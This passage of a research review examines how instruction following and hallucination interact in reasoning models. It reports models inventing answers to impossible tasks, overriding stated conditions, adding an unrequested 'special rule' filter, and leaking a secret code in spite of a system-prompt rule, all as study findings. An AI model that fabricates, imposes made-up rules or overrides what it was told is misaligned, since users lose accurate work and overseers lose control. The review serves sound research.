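Researchers had found a related conflict before large reasoning models existed. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts, then trained it on general instruction-following data. Its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But on tasks where it had to write its own sentences, its faithfulness to the supplied texts fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer answers explained only part of this drop, because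 short answers also became much less faithful.

Wu and colleagues also found that training for faithfulness can weaken instruction following. When they trained Vicuna-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions, to stick to supplied texts, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data helped somewhat. They got better results by having the mixed model write several answers to each prompt, scoring the answers for both faithfulness and instruction following, and training the model further on the best ones. This improved faithfulness by up to 18.8% over training on the mixture alone, without lowering the instruction-following score.

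But the prompts for the tasks with supplied texts told the model not to add new information. A model that became less faithful to those texts also got worse at following that instruction, even as its general instruction-following score rose. The finding shows a conflict between two kinds of instruction following, because training a model to be helpful on open-ended requests made it worse at staying within a source.

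OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar conflict in a test where reasoning models received questions about charts without the charts. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered anyway about 34% of the time, whether the output rules were strict or lenient. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time with lenient rules and 88.8% with strict ones, such as an instruction to output only an integer. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2 had prioritized strict instruction following over abstaining. Since GPT-5.1 showed no such difference, the effect seems to depend on how a developer trains a model.

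### Permission to decline

One reply to this line of argument is that the conflict comes from prompts that leave the model no honest option. If the user allows the model to leave a field blank or explain that it can't meet the instruction, declining counts as compliance. Niimi recommends offering such an option but did not test it.

In simple tests, telling models to abstain when necessary can help them decline questions without answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered all 100 questions that they should have declined, then declined all 100 when given this instruction. The older GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Removing permission to decline can have the opposite effect. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), a small Llama model declined 91% of the time when the prompt explicitly allowed it and 58% when it didn't, though the other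 models barely changed.

A model could pass such tests by declining every question, so the tests must also include solvable ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. Telling models that a problem might be unsolvable made them fabricate fewer solutions, and they still rarely declined the solvable problems.

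Xiros and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, one to predict whether a problem was unsolvable and the other to predict whether the model would say so. For the larger of two Qwen reasoning models, the warning changed only the prediction of what the model would say in 31% of cases, and only the prediction of whether the problem was unsolvable in 12%. This suggests that the warning works mainly by changing what a model is prepared to say, and less by helping it recognize that a problem is unsolvable.

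Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested permission more directly. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post. They could see how many likes and replies it had, but not the replies themselves, so any description of people's opinions was an invention. The models answered in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, and in a form that required an answer in every field. The table gives the share of responses with invented reactions:

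| Model | Prose | Form with the option | Form without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Permission removed the conflict for GPT-5.5, which ran at high reasoning effort, but did little for the open-weight models. These small models, with at most 26 billion parameters, also invented reactions in prose, where they were free to report that they had no evidence, so the required fields can't have been the main cause of their hallucinations. When the form required an answer, an explicit instruction not to infer people's feelings didn't help four of the six models that Usman tried it on.

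Models don't always invent an answer when information is missing, though. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that no model invented a specific answer in any of 5,760 responses to questions about facts that the supplied text never stated.

Haiku avoided inventing anything in the last column by refusing to fill in the form in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These refusals were honest, but an automatic adherence check would mark them as failures because they broke the format instruction. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), GPT-5.2 failed an instruction to avoid a particular letter 493 times. In 443 of those cases, it used the letter while explaining that the task was infeasible. Honest refusals can therefore lower a model's instruction-following score.

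A model may answer an impossible problem even when it has a clear option to decline. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave models engineering problems about steel beams. When the load would make the beam collapse, one of the four quantities the model had to calculate had no valid value, so the correct response was "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 rejected only 3 of 20 impossible beams under the ordinary rule. It rejected 10 when the rule told it to decline if any quantity had no valid value, and 14 when it could mark each quantity separately and so keep its three valid answers. It never rejected a solvable beam in these tests. The benefit of marking each quantity separately did not carry over consistently to new problems.

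Even with the clearer rule, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs, which included spinning disks as well as beams. In 10 of those 21 responses, it stated that the load or speed was over the limit, then labelled the problem "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40 and made no mistakes on the solvable designs. Opus 5 could evidently judge feasibility, so its errors arose when it also had to produce a full answer.

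Raising the penalty for wrong answers had mixed results. When a wrong answer lost nine points and a correct one earned one, Opus 5 rejected every impossible disk problem, up from half of them. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 solvable beam problems.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) found a similar gap in programming. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that no code could satisfy, such as a request to use a software package that doesn't exist. The models were free to refuse, but did so in only 31% of responses and wrote code with no real basis in 54%. About a fifth of those hallucinated responses contained a statement that something might be wrong, followed by the code.

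Reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 68% of the requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning coding model of the same size. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate at 23%, is a reasoning model, but it sometimes reached its output limit while still reasoning and gave no answer.

Dasu and colleagues suggest that software could ask a model whether a request is feasible before asking the model to carry it out. Yang and Wang suggest the same, but caution that researchers still need to test how many impossible requests this check would catch and how many solvable ones it would block.

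## The case that the two failures are mostly separate

The third view, unlike the first two, is that following instructions mostly doesn't affect how much a model hallucinates, because the two failures have different causes. A model breaks an instruction when it has too little control over its wording, or when it loses track of the instruction while working on the problem. It hallucinates when it lacks knowledge or draws a bad inference. For example, a model can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia but use a comma when told not to, or follow an instruction to answer in JSON but give the capital as Sydney.

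Research on the causes of hallucination partly supports this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, attributes hallucinations to overconfidence about knowledge that a model hasn't properly absorbed, and to a mismatch between how uncertain a model is and how often it is right. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity on factual questions and traces false answers to poor coordination between the parts involved in recalling facts, checking them and writing the answer, so a model can hallucinate about something it has stored. None of these causes has an obvious connection with whether a model follows formatting instructions, such as one about commas.

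### Broken instructions with right answers

The published ReasonIF scores show that a model can often break an instruction in its trace and still answer correctly. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction in 11% of traces and answered 77% of questions correctly. On 300 questions, that is about 267 broken instructions and 231 correct answers. The total is 498, which exceeds the number of questions by 198, so the model must have broken the instruction and still answered correctly on at least 198 questions.

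If v is the share of traces that break the instruction and c is the share that lead to a right answer, the share that do both is at least v + c − 1. Here v is 0.89 and c is 0.77, so at least 66% of all traces broke the instruction and led to a right answer. That is at least 74% of the traces that broke the instruction.

The calculation only works if both figures come from the same runs, which rules out the results of Yakovleva and colleagues, who measured accuracy without the instructions. Fu and colleagues give suitable figures for final answers. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three instructions to each of 420 maths problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B followed all its instructions in 15.5% of responses and solved 67.6% of the problems, so at least 52% of its responses broke an instruction and were still correct.

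These minimums show that a trace that breaks the instruction usually still leads to a right answer, but the two failures could be related. If they were unrelated, GPT-OSS-20B would break the instruction and answer correctly in about 69% of traces, just above the minimum. The same totals are also consistent with a strong link in either direction. Right answers might have followed all 33 compliant traces and 74% of the others, or none of the compliant traces and 87% of the others.

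A right answer doesn't prove that the trace was free of hallucinations either. If half of GPT-OSS-20B's traces contained a hallucination, the same calculation would guarantee only that at least 39% of traces broke the instruction and contained no hallucination.

Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, directly measured the correlation between following instructions and being accurate, but in answers rather than traces. Models had to explain concepts such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, and three AI judges scored each answer for length and accuracy. The correlation was 0.193, not statistically significant, and Baxi concludes that the two are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are compatible with any correlation from about zero to 0.4. The judges also agreed closely on length but poorly on accuracy, and noisy scores make a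 correlation look weaker than it is. The paper gives two different lists of models and two totals for the number of experiments, so its result deserves little weight.

### Turning reasoning on and off

If models broke instructions because they reasoned badly or too little, letting them reason should help. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested this with Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the model or the prompt. The test used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. The table shows the share of prompts on which the final answer followed every instruction, and the share that switched between pass and fail when reasoning was turned on.

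| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change (points) | Prompts that switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 11.5% |

Reasoning made little difference overall because it fixed nearly as many answers as it spoiled. The effect depended on the type of instruction. The average pass rate rose by 5.3 points on five types that involve planning or counting across the whole answer, such as writing a certain number of words or using a letter a certain number of times. It fell by 8.5 points on nine types that require exact wording or formatting, such as using no commas, writing only in lower case or ending with a specified phrase. The other 11 types showed no consistent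 change.

Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the groups were bound to differ on Qwen3. A fairer test applied the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. With reasoning on, all four improved by 11 to 20 points on the planning instructions and got worse by 5 to 10 points on the precise ones, even though reasoning didn't lower any model's overall score.

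Part of the loss on precise instructions came from longer answers, which leave more room for errors such as a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Whether or not length caused them, the failures look like slips in wording rather than gaps in knowledge.

### Mentioning a rule without following it

A model might also break a rule because it never considered the rule. To test this, Senthil Kumar split each trace into overlapping passages and used a small model, trained to rank search results, to score each passage's relevance to a description of the rule. The trace's score was that of its highest-scoring passage. In a check of this method, the correct rule scored higher than a rule from another prompt in 49 of 50 examples.

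Relevance barely predicted whether the final answer followed the rule. The correlation was about 0.02 for planning instructions, −0.05 for precise ones and 0.15 for the rest. In 39 cases, a model followed a planning instruction without reasoning but broke it with reasoning. The traces in those cases had an average relevance of 2.82, compared with 1.28 in the 73 cases where reasoning fixed the failure. Models evidently broke rules they had just written about. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses the term "response realization failures" for cases where the trace gets the instructions right but the answer breaks them.

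However, the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A high score only shows that some passage in the trace is about the rule. About half the time, the best-matching passage came in the first third of the trace, where models often restate the task. If almost every trace restates the rule, the score will not distinguish traces that apply it carefully from traces that only mention it. The correlation also depends on the measure used, since a simpler measure of text similarity gave about 0.21 for precise instructions.

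Senthil Kumar then looked inside four of the Qwen3 models with activation patching, a technique that copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. For each instruction that a model followed in only one of the two modes, the experiment had these steps:

1. Run the model in the mode where it succeeded, and record its internal activity while it reads the prompt.
2. Run it in the mode where it failed, replacing the activity of one component in one layer with the recorded version.
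3. Let the model write a new response, and check whether it now follows the instruction.

A successful patch suggests that the model's processing of the prompt already contained something useful for following the instruction before the model wrote anything. In 52% of the 156 failures on precise instructions and 31% of the 59 failures on planning instructions, at least one patch worked. Many failures of wording therefore seem to depend partly on how the model processes the prompt, so a false step in its reasoning can't fully explain them.

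The two groups aren't directly comparable. The failures on precise instructions occurred with reasoning on, and those on planning instructions occurred with it off, so the patches went in opposite directions. A patch might also succeed by luck, because almost any disturbance changes the wording and may happen to remove a comma.

### Losing attention to the instruction

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, propose that reasoning draws a model's attention away from its instructions. They tested 15 models, or more than 20 according to the conference version, on IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts that combine several requirements, which can depend on one another. For most models, they compared direct answers with answers to prompts that told the model to think step by step first.

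Step-by-step thinking lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B had the largest drop on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%. But it is not a large reasoning model, and asking it to think step by step also changed its prompt. Models with built-in reasoning had much smaller drops. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than one point on each benchmark with its thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored at most two points below DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning.

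To measure attention, Li and colleagues used the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens whenever it generates a new one. GPT-4o first marked the parts of each prompt that stated a constraint. If C is the set of tokens in those parts, and aⱼ is the weight on token j averaged across the model's attention heads, then the constraint attention in one layer is:

α = (1/|C|) Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

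They averaged α over the answer, once with reasoning and once without. Reasoning usually lowered the average, and the drop tended to be larger on prompts where reasoning had made the answer worse.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, because attention weights always add up to 1. A model that spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt would give each token 1%. After a 300-token trace, it would give each token 0.25%, even though it still weighted them all equally. The difference between prompts where reasoning helped and prompts where it hurt is more informative, since there was a trace in both cases. But the published comparisons come from two models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they don't show that lower attention caused the failures.

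Li and colleagues also read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Sometimes the model planned the content carefully but forgot a simple rule, such as a word limit. In other cases it broke a rule by adding something helpful, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be only in another language, or a comment after a reply that was supposed to be only a quotation. A translation can be accurate and still break the instruction, so these cases show especially clearly that a model can fail to follow instructions without hallucinating.

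The two studies disagree about which instructions benefit from reasoning. Li and colleagues say that it improves exact wording, among other things. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly left off the final full stop after a required closing phrase only when it reasoned first. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning reduced compliance with some instructions, including those that require a closing phrase. Li and colleagues based their list on reading individual cases, whereas Senthil Kumar measured pass rates, which are a better guide to what usually happens.

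### From answers to traces

Both studies are about instructions for the final answer. Senthil Kumar deleted the trace before scoring, and Li and colleagues say they, too, assessed the answer, although one of their examples doesn't fit this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a haiku using only Italian and no commas. The haiku met both rules, but the response failed the comma rule because the trace contained commas. The response passed the language rule even though the trace was mostly in English.

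Results for answers may not carry over to traces, because training can improve instruction following in one while damaging it in the other. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their privacy paper, scores the two separately. With the weights that were best at following instructions in the trace, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's trace score on IFEval rose from 38% to 68%, but its answer score fell from 90% to 54%.

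The training experiment by Yakovleva and colleagues provides better evidence about traces. Many of the corrections that sharply raised adherence were scripted edits, such as capitalizing letters or removing a comma, that contained no information about the problem. If weak reasoning had been the main cause of the broken instructions, such edits should not have fixed so many of them.

Trace adherence doesn't seem to be a single ability either. When Yakovleva and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-32B for compliant traces, it followed 100% of language instructions and 97% of comma instructions, but still no JSON instructions. It had never produced a compliant JSON trace before training, so there was probably nothing to reward. Their most effective method reached 97% adherence on the six types of instruction in the training data but only 34% on three new ones, such as comparing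 two approaches under set headings. If training on one kind of instruction helps so unevenly with others, it seems less likely to help a model avoid false statements.

### A possible shared cause

Losing track of the prompt could cause both failures, though, which weakens the claim that they are separate. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) argues that models hallucinate when familiar associations outweigh the information in the prompt. In one example, the prompt described a little-known person called Elon Ganor, but concepts related to Elon Musk dominated the model's internal representation. The better a model's final layer matched the context of the prompt, the lower its hallucination rate, with a correlation of −0.863. The paper counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so this correlation may partly reflect other errors.

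A model that loses track of a name in the prompt could lose track of an instruction in the same way. *LogicIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions with complex logic, groups hallucinated steps and ignored constraints into a single error category, misunderstanding an instruction, which was among the three most common.

Adding instructions to the maths problems in MathIF lowered accuracy for 21 of the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested. For the smallest distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, accuracy fell from 53% to 32%. The extra wrong answers may not involve hallucinations, but they show that following instructions and solving problems can interfere with each other.

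### Form and content instructions

Most of this evidence concerns form instructions, where it is easiest to argue that the two failures are separate. No published study appears to have compared form and content instructions while also counting hallucinations, so it is unclear how separate the failures are for content instructions.

The two failures do seem to be separate for rules about leaving information out, since a trace that reveals a user's real address breaks such a rule without saying anything false. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) told reasoning models to replace private details in their traces with placeholders, such as the word "address" for an actual address. Most models did this in less than 1% of traces, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did it in 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces used at least one private detail.

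The privacy training by Puerto and colleagues comes closest to comparing form and content. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model improved by 30 points at following IFEval's instructions in the trace, which are mostly about form, and by 52 points on a privacy test about not revealing passwords and secrets. Neither test measured false statements.

The two failures are harder to separate for an instruction such as "use only the facts in this passage", because breaking it often counts as a hallucination by definition. But a model can still hallucinate while working only from the passage, for example by misreading a date.

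The two failures look most separate for instructions that require no knowledge or skill the model lacks, such as avoiding commas or withholding a password. This distinction may be more useful than the one between form and content. An instruction to think in an unfamiliar language concerns only form and a restriction on publication dates concerns content, but both caused errors when the model lacked the knowledge or skill they required.

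## When a model misstates the request in its own reasoning

A model can have the knowledge and skill a task needs and still fail because it misstates the request in its reasoning trace. A misstated request omits or alters something the user or the system asked for, or adds a requirement that neither gave. For example, a user asks for a recipe without nuts, the trace begins, "The user wants a recipe without dairy," and the model writes a dairy-free recipe with almonds. The opening sentence is false, so it is a trace hallucination, and it also explains why the model broke the instruction.

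Whether misstating the request is one failure or two affects how closely hallucination and instruction following seem to be linked. Part of the apparent link comes only from how some researchers define hallucination, so it helps to remove that part first.

### Definitions that create a link

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) lists "instruction inconsistency" as a type of hallucination. In its example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and counts as a hallucination only because the user wanted a translation.

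Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, apply a similar scheme to individual steps of mathematical reasoning. They trained a process reward model with six detectors, one for each type of hallucination:

| Type | Example of a faulty step |
| --- | --- |
| Context inconsistency | The user gave away 2 apples, and the step says 3. |
| Instruction inconsistency | The user wants 25 ÷ 100 as a fraction, and the step gives 0.25. |
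| Logical inconsistency | The model notes that a week has 7 days, then multiplies 24 hours by 6. |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| Fabrication | Atlantis has about 1.2 million people. |

The step that gives 0.25 is the only one in the table without a false or unsupported statement. A researcher could drop instruction inconsistency and keep the other five types, because Li, Luo and Du label each type separately.

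Other schemes also count broken instructions as hallucinations. *HAD* (2025) includes outputs with the wrong format, length or tone. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as a response that fails to satisfy at least one instruction in the query. *HalluScan* (2026) makes "instruction hallucination" one of its three main categories, and *HalluClear* (2026) uses the same term for when an agent operating a screen ignores an instruction, such as one to click the back button. Under the broadest of these definitions, a trace written in lower case counts as a hallucination if the user asked for capitals, even if everything in it is true.

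Counting every broken instruction as a hallucination can create a correlation between the two failures where there was none. Suppose 50 of 100 traces break their instruction, and 10 of those 50 contain a false statement, as do 10 of the 50 compliant traces. The correlation is then zero. If every broken instruction also counts as a hallucination, all 50 non-compliant traces are counted as hallucinating, compared with 10 of the 50 compliant ones, and the correlation rises to 0.82 although the traces are the same.

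### What remains

The remedy is to count a hallucination only where the trace contains a false or unsupported statement. This removes the 0.25 and the untranslated question, but some misstated requests remain:

| What the trace does with "no nuts" | Example | False statement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omits it | The trace plans a cake and never mentions nuts. | No |
| Alters it | "The user wants no dairy." | Yes |
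| Invents an addition | "The user wants no nuts and under 500 calories." | Yes |

A model that omits part of the request when restating it can break the instruction without hallucinating. Inventing a requirement is a hallucination, but the model may still follow the instruction. For example, if the user asks for a nut-free recipe and the model adds a 400-calorie requirement, a nut-free recipe with 400 calories still meets the request. Both failures occur together most clearly when the model alters the request and then acts on the altered version.

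Researchers can label omissions and inventions separately. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, gave DeepSeek-R1 written descriptions of software and asked for class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a program and how they relate. They annotated 60 traces by hand. In one description, tables consist of rows and columns, but the trace left out the columns. In another, a film shop orders any film it doesn't have, and the trace added a supplier and a restocking order that weren't in the description.

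Of the errors Rahmanian and colleagues found, 30.9% were mismatches between the description and the trace. The rest arose within the reasoning or between the reasoning and the final code. Almost half of the mismatches were invented details, such as a date of birth for each patient when the description mentioned only "new patient information". It is debatable whether that is a hallucination, because a designer has to choose some details and a date of birth is a sensible one. Rahmanian and colleagues count it because, under their rule, everything the trace commits to must have a basis in the text. Their percentages show how common each type of error is relative to the others, but not whether a trace with invented details is also more likely to leave something out.

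### When a model overrides a condition it has read

Researchers also disagree about whether altering a request is a hallucination. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known puzzles and maths problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the growth in the original Fibonacci rabbit problem instead. Another prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated this as a typing error.

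Jang and colleagues argue that this isn't hallucination, because the model understands the condition and then overrides it in favour of a familiar solution. They had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the puzzle's conditions. Reasoning made Qwen3-235B more likely to note the conditions but much less likely to follow them. With reasoning on, 97% of its responses passed the check, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. With reasoning off, 86% passed, and 74% of those were right.

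This is good evidence about the cause of the error, but it doesn't show whether the trace contains a hallucination. A statement in the trace that the rabbits are temporarily infertile contradicts the prompt, regardless of how the model interpreted it earlier. Suggesting that the user may have made a typing error is a poor guess, but not a false claim. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) uses the word "hallucination" for a similar failure, in which a prompt redefines a logical operator and the model ignores the new definition.

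### Three stages at which compliance fails

Kariyappa and Suh's *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, from June 2026, comes closest to measuring how often misstating a request leads a model to break an instruction. It covers conversations in which two instructions conflict and the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source. For example, a system prompt, which usually comes from the company running the application, outranks a user's message.

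If I is the set of all instructions in the conversation, the model should follow those in the active set A:

A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with i}

In words, the model should drop every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one and follow the rest. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three ways to fail:

- Identification: the trace omits or misstates an instruction in the active set.
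- Conflict resolution: the trace identifies the instructions but settles on the wrong ones, for example by letting the user overrule the system prompt.
- Response realization: the trace reaches the right decision, but the answer doesn't carry it out.

In an example of the last kind, the system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction never to include it in a response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The trace included a reminder that the access code must not appear, but the answer revealed it. The trace, as described, contains no false statement, so a model can break an instruction in this way without hallucinating in its trace.

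The diagnosis had four steps:

1. Put the system instruction first, add 0, 4 or 8 unrelated exchanges, and end with a user message that conflicts with the instruction.
2. Check the final answer with a program.
3. Have a judge model review each failure and discard any in which the program enforced a requirement that the instruction didn't clearly state.
4. Have a judge read the trace and record whether it identified both instructions, recognized the conflict and ranked them correctly. A fixed rule then assigns the failure to the first stage that went wrong.

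The experiments used Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At each distance, there were 541 conflicts over rules such as letter case, word counts and forbidden words, and 1,860 over safety instructions such as keeping a code secret.

Models generally broke more instructions as the distance grew, and the type of failure on formatting and wording rules also changed. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6 mostly failed at conflict resolution, but identification failures increasingly replaced these as the distance grew. Gemma shifted in the same direction, though it broke far fewer rules overall. On safety instructions, Qwen3.6 still failed mainly at conflict resolution, while Claude failed mostly at realization. How often a misstated request causes a failure therefore depends on the model, the type of instruction and the length of the conversation.

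A model that leaves an instruction out of its reasoning may still be able to find it. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user asked for a French version of the previous reply. Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated it from the user's request, and never when there were eight. When Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma directly whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right, even after eight exchanges. This suggests that the instruction was still accessible and that Gemma failed to use it.

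Identification failures can't be used to measure hallucinations, because the published categories don't separate omissions from false statements. A trace that never mentions the English-only rule and one that describes it as a French-only rule both count as identification failures, but only the second contains a false statement. The category is also broader in practice than its definition. When a trace identifies both instructions but not the conflict between them, the main text counts this as a failure of conflict resolution, but the scoring rule in the appendix counts it as an identification failure.

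The larger problem is that the judge diagnosed only the failures. Suppose it finds a misstated instruction in 60% of the traces behind non-compliant answers. If 60% of the traces behind compliant answers also contain one, misstating the instruction made no difference, but if only 5% do, it probably mattered a great deal. Nobody can calculate the correlation between misstating an instruction and failing to follow it unless the compliant cases are diagnosed too. The judge also had the information that each answer had failed, which may have made it more likely to find fault with the trace.

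### Invented links in a graph

Better evidence that misstating a problem causes wrong answers comes from the graph-colouring puzzles in which models added links that weren't in the prompt. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1. Their main set had 500 graphs, each with eight points and four colours, and 306 had a solution. Each prompt listed every link and came in two versions, one describing numbered points and the other describing friends who didn't want to wear the same colour of shirt.

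When the models made mistakes, they mostly declared a solvable puzzle impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg searched the traces for invented links with a script and checked the apparent cases by hand. Gemini and o3-mini didn't show their traces, so for these models they searched the explanations in the answers, and only where the explanations were detailed enough. For each wrong "impossible", they then tested whether the puzzle really would have been impossible with the invented links added. The share of errors that passed this test varied enormously, as the two highest published figures and the lowest show:

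| Model and version of the prompt | Wrong "impossible" answers | Correct if the invented links were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, numbered points | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, numbered points | 143 | 17 (12%) |

A smaller puzzle shows how this happens. Ann is friends with Ben, and Ben is friends with Cal. The only shirts are red and blue, and friends must wear different colours. One solution is for Ann and Cal to wear red and Ben to wear blue. But suppose the model adds a friendship between Ann and Cal in its reasoning trace. It then correctly infers that three people who are all friends with one another need three colours, and concludes that the puzzle is impossible. Every step after the invented friendship is valid, but the model has answered a different puzzle from the one in the request.

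Valid reasoning preserves the conditions it starts from, not the conditions in the prompt. If S(E) is the set of colourings that satisfy the links in E, then adding a link e can only remove solutions:

S(E ∪ {e}) ⊆ S(E)

An invented link can therefore make a solvable puzzle look impossible. But if the model still finds a colouring, it also works for the real puzzle, because it satisfies every real link as well as the invented one. Forgetting a link instead allows colourings that break the stated conditions. Heyman and Zylberberg didn't search for forgotten links, which are harder to detect, but the scarcity of invalid colourings suggests that forgotten links were less common than invented ones.

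This is also why many responses contained an invented link and still gave the right answer. Some of the puzzles were impossible anyway, and others remained solvable with the extra link. Sometimes the model noticed and corrected its mistake.

An invented link in a trace might also be a symptom of an error rather than its cause, since a trace doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. Models most often invented links between the highest-numbered points, especially 6 and 7, so Heyman and Zylberberg tested this with solvable puzzles that would become impossible if 6 and 7 were linked. Almost all the models made more errors on these than on other solvable puzzles with similar numbers of links. Each comparison puzzle would also have become impossible with some extra link, so the two sets differed mainly in whether that link was the one models tend to invent. Because the test uses only the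 final answers, it is good evidence that the invented links caused errors.

The models could make these errors while following the formatting instructions. The prompt told them to end with the word "Impossible" if there was no solution, so a model that wrongly concluded there was none followed the instruction by writing "Impossible". A program that checked only the format would pass the answer. These hallucinations count as non-compliance only if compliance includes respecting the facts stated in the problem.

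### Invented rules in a game

A model can also invent a rule that nobody gave it. In *Phantom Guardrails* (July 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues asked models to improve the software around a game-playing agent. Each model saw records of 12 short games on a four-by-four board. It could add any of four filters to the agent, including one to block violations of a "special rule". Every recorded move was legal and labelled as such, so that filter wasn't needed.

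Five models did 12 runs each in every condition, and Wang, Chen and colleagues counted the runs that added the special-rule filter:

| Pattern in the recorded moves | Change to the prompt | Runs that added the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0 of 60 |
| Some squares repeated by chance | None | 15 of 60 |
| Some squares repeated by chance | Note that the rules are complete | 0 of 60 |
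| Some squares repeated by chance | No mention of failures | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated squares, planted on purpose | None | 13 of 60 |
| Same column, diagonal or corners, planted on purpose | None | 0 of 180 |

Repeated squares resemble moves that familiar board games restrict, such as moving to an occupied square or repeating a position. The other planted patterns were just as regular but don't correspond to a well-known rule. One response from GLM-5.1 justified the filter by citing "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The models evidently filled a gap in the rules with a rule from elsewhere, rather than reacting to just any pattern.

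A short note stating that the legality labels were authoritative and that the game had no hidden or additional rules closed the gap. GLM-5.1 still noticed the repeated squares, but its responses either treated them as a possible weakness in strategy or added no filter. A similar reminder worked less well on the altered maths problems. When Jang and colleagues added a statement that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on competition problems whose conditions it had noted rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording. A note may help more when a model is filling in something the prompt leaves out than when it is overriding something the prompt states.

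The invented rule is both a hallucination and a failure to follow instructions. The prompt told the models to remove any unwarranted filter, so adding this one broke an instruction, and the reason they gave for it was false. But the prompt also said that the games were failing and asked for filters that would remove the failures. The models invented a rule only when the prompt presupposed a problem, so the result also fits the view that trying to comply can cause hallucination.

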